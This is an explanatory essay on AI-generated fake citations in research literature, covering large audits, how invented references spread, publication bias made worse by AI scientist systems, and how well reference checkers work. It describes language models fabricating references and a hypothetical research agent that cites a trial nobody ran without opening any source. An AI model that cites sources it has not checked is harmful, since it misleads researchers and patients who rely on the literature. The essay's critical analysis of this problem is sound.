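The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Cornell University that examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team looked up each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, and the team retried titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

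Some real references fail to match a database record because they are obscure or badly formatted. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often this happened before ChatGPT existed and counted only the excess over that rate. If 1.0% of references had failed to match before and 1.3% failed now, they would estimate that 0.3% were hallucinated, without identifying which ones. This corrects for matching errors that occur at a constant rate. The estimate would be too high if authors had also started citing more work that the databases miss, such as very recent papers.

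By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That came to about 12,700 references a month, almost two thirds of them in PubMed Central, where the team evidently scaled up from its sample. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, assuming that the trends continued through the last four months of the year. The total is a statistical estimate and nobody has a list of the individual references, but TRT Haber, a Turkish news site, reported that researchers had found 147,000 fake sources.

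La Opinión misstated another figure, reporting that almost 90% of biomedical papers in December 2025 showed signs that AI had generated them. According to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the underlying estimate is that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. That could include papers in which a chatbot only corrected the English.

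An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues used a stricter method and found far fewer cases. It checked about 97 million references that had a digital identifier, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The audit counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier didn't match the details given and its title couldn't be found in the main databases. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

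The problem looks much bigger in the Cornell figures for PubMed Central. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references are unmatched rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about one paper in 70, which is more than six times the *Lancet* rate for 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from invented references without an identifier. The *Lancet* audit could not detect these, so its count is best read as a minimum. The Cornell figure is a less certain estimate of the total, but both rose steeply.

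Smaller audits found similar results. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference among those published at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated, using deliberately strict rules. At the field's main conference, the confirmed number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

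Wholly fake papers explain little of the rise in unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most likely, many authors accept some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. An invented reference shows that nobody read the cited source, though it doesn't make the paper's own result wrong.

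Zhao and colleagues found that unmatched references are more common in papers whose wording suggests AI use, and in fields where such wording is common (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields). This statistical link doesn't prove that a language model wrote any particular reference. The *Lancet* audit also mentions paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as a possible cause.

### How a false reference gains support

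Google Scholar can list a work it has never found if other papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for works that don't seem to exist. But their method treated a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it would not count an invented reference that enough authors had copied. This is one reason to think the Cornell estimate is too low.

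A research agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it is looking for evidence that a drug protects the kidneys, and it finds an entry for a trial that nobody ran but four papers cite. The agent can't open the text, but that is also true of many real papers behind paywalls. It takes the claim from one of the four papers and cites the trial in its report. If someone publishes the report, the next agent will find five citations, and the claim will look better supported.

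Researchers have demonstrated parts of this loop. False references get into papers, and existing checks remove few of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, which kept 85.3% of the hallucinated references. Chatbots have repeated a planted claim, and a journal article has cited that claim.

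The later steps are predictions. Nobody seems to have measured how much research agents add to the errors already in the literature, or whether a model trained on papers with false references invents more of them. Zhao and colleagues expect a feedback loop because developers train models on many of the same open-access papers. Developers can filter their data, though, and an agent that opens every source before citing it could reduce the errors in the literature. Hallucinated references were still increasing in August 2025, despite better tools.

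### Nineteen results in a drawer

Honest papers can also mislead an agent. Suppose 20 teams test whether a supplement improves memory, and it has no effect. Each team uses the 5% significance level, so each has a 5% chance of getting a positive result anyway. The expected number of positive results is 20 × 0.05 = 1. (The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.) Suppose exactly one team gets a positive result and publishes it, while the other 19 move on without publishing.

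An agent that searches the literature will find one paper reporting a significant effect and nothing that contradicts it. If it could see all 20 results, it would find one success in 20 attempts, which is the number expected by chance. Reading the paper more carefully won't reveal this, and neither will asking ten more agents, because they will find the same paper.

If the supplement worked and each of the 20 teams had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 16 positive papers would appear. A lone paper is therefore a warning sign to someone who knows that 20 teams tried. The agent doesn't know this, so it can't distinguish this case from one where only one team ever looked. A human specialist may have heard at a conference that nobody else can reproduce the effect, but an agent usually has only the written record.

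*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI scientist systems will make this old problem, known as publication bias, much worse. The paper defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. These estimates are rough, because a replication can fail even when the original claim is true, and Chauhan chose fields with well-documented replication problems.

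Chauhan argues that an agent widens the gap in three steps. Its search favours positive papers, partly because authors often leave negative findings out of their abstracts. Its summary then makes mixed evidence sound more consistent than it is. Finally, an automated reviewer favours the confident, novel version. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined factor of 2.18.

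There is evidence for each step separately. Chauhan cites a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones, and another in which language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of cases. But the multipliers are assumptions, as Chauhan acknowledges, and nobody has measured them in a working AI scientist system. The paper also multiplies the psychology gap by 2.18 to get 1.22, although a difference between two proportions can't exceed 1. The 2.18 is best ignored, but the direction of the effect is much easier to believe.

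Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the theory that using willpower leaves people with less of it. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication across many laboratories in 2016 found little support. An agent that retrieved only the early papers might propose it as a promising basis for new treatments. This is a thought experiment, and ego depletion is a slightly odd choice for it because the failed replication is famous and a competent search would find it. The hypothetical supplement is more dangerous because even a good search would miss its 19 failures. Finding them would require the databases of null results that Chauhan recommends.

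### What journals and conferences have tried

Many journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but this doesn't seem to have restrained it much. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by He and Bu whose title states that journals' AI policies "fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing". Disclosure may still be worth having, but readers can't tell from it whether the authors checked what the chatbot wrote. It also does little to single out the risky papers now that most biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance.

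TRT Haber reports that Elsevier, Nature and many medical journals hold human authors responsible for work done with AI. That responsibility gives authors a reason to check their references only if they are likely to be caught, and for false references that has been unlikely. Some venues are now adding penalties. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* news report that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv. ACL, a leading language-technology conference, found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, which shows that conferences can detect them if they check. It also issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review. It is too early to say whether the penalties deter anyone, since the Cornell data end in August 2025 and the *Lancet* data in February 2026.

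Penalties need reliable detection, which software does not yet provide. Badalova and Mayr tried five reference checkers on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious faults, such as the wrong authors.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
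| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At these rates, if an author cited 50 sound references, RefChecker would wrongly flag about 25 of them and HalluCiteChecker about 14. If 27 references in 10,000 are invented, as the Cornell estimate for PubMed Central implies, RefChecker would flag about 26 of them along with some 5,000 sound ones, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. The test used only three documents, and HalRef is designed for papers in ACL's format, so the tools may do better elsewhere. They would have to do much better before an editor could reject a paper based on their results alone.

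The objection that such checks burden honest authors is therefore serious, and they burden some more than others. The databases cover some literatures poorly, including journals in languages other than English, so a historian of Ottoman medicine will probably get more false alarms than a computer scientist. Penalties would fall mostly on inexperienced researchers. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers know the literature less well and so find it harder to spot an invented title.

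How much work the flags create depends largely on who handles them. An author who has read her sources can clear a false alarm by pasting in a link, whereas an editor has to search for each one. It would be sensible for authors to run the checker before submitting, and for a person at the journal to look only at the references the authors couldn't resolve. Bans should be for cases that someone has confirmed by hand.

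Limits on AI reviewing address a different danger, that nobody with judgment reads the paper. TRT Haber says a Stanford study found that AI had written 17% of peer reviews, though the site's handling of the Cornell estimate is a reason for caution. ICML rejected papers by reviewers who broke its limits, which shows that a conference can punish violations, but not that human reviews have improved. Banning all software from reviewing would be a mistake, because looking up 60 cited titles is the sort of work that people skip.

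None of these reference checkers would have stopped bixonimania from reaching *Cureus*, because the preprint existed, its title was correct and its link worked. Zhao and colleagues think real references that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones, and reliable ways to detect these mismatches are still in development. For the few references that an argument relies on, a journal could ask authors to quote the passage that supports them. This would take an honest author a few minutes, and anyone looking for one in the bixonimania preprint would have had a good chance of noticing the made-up individuals.
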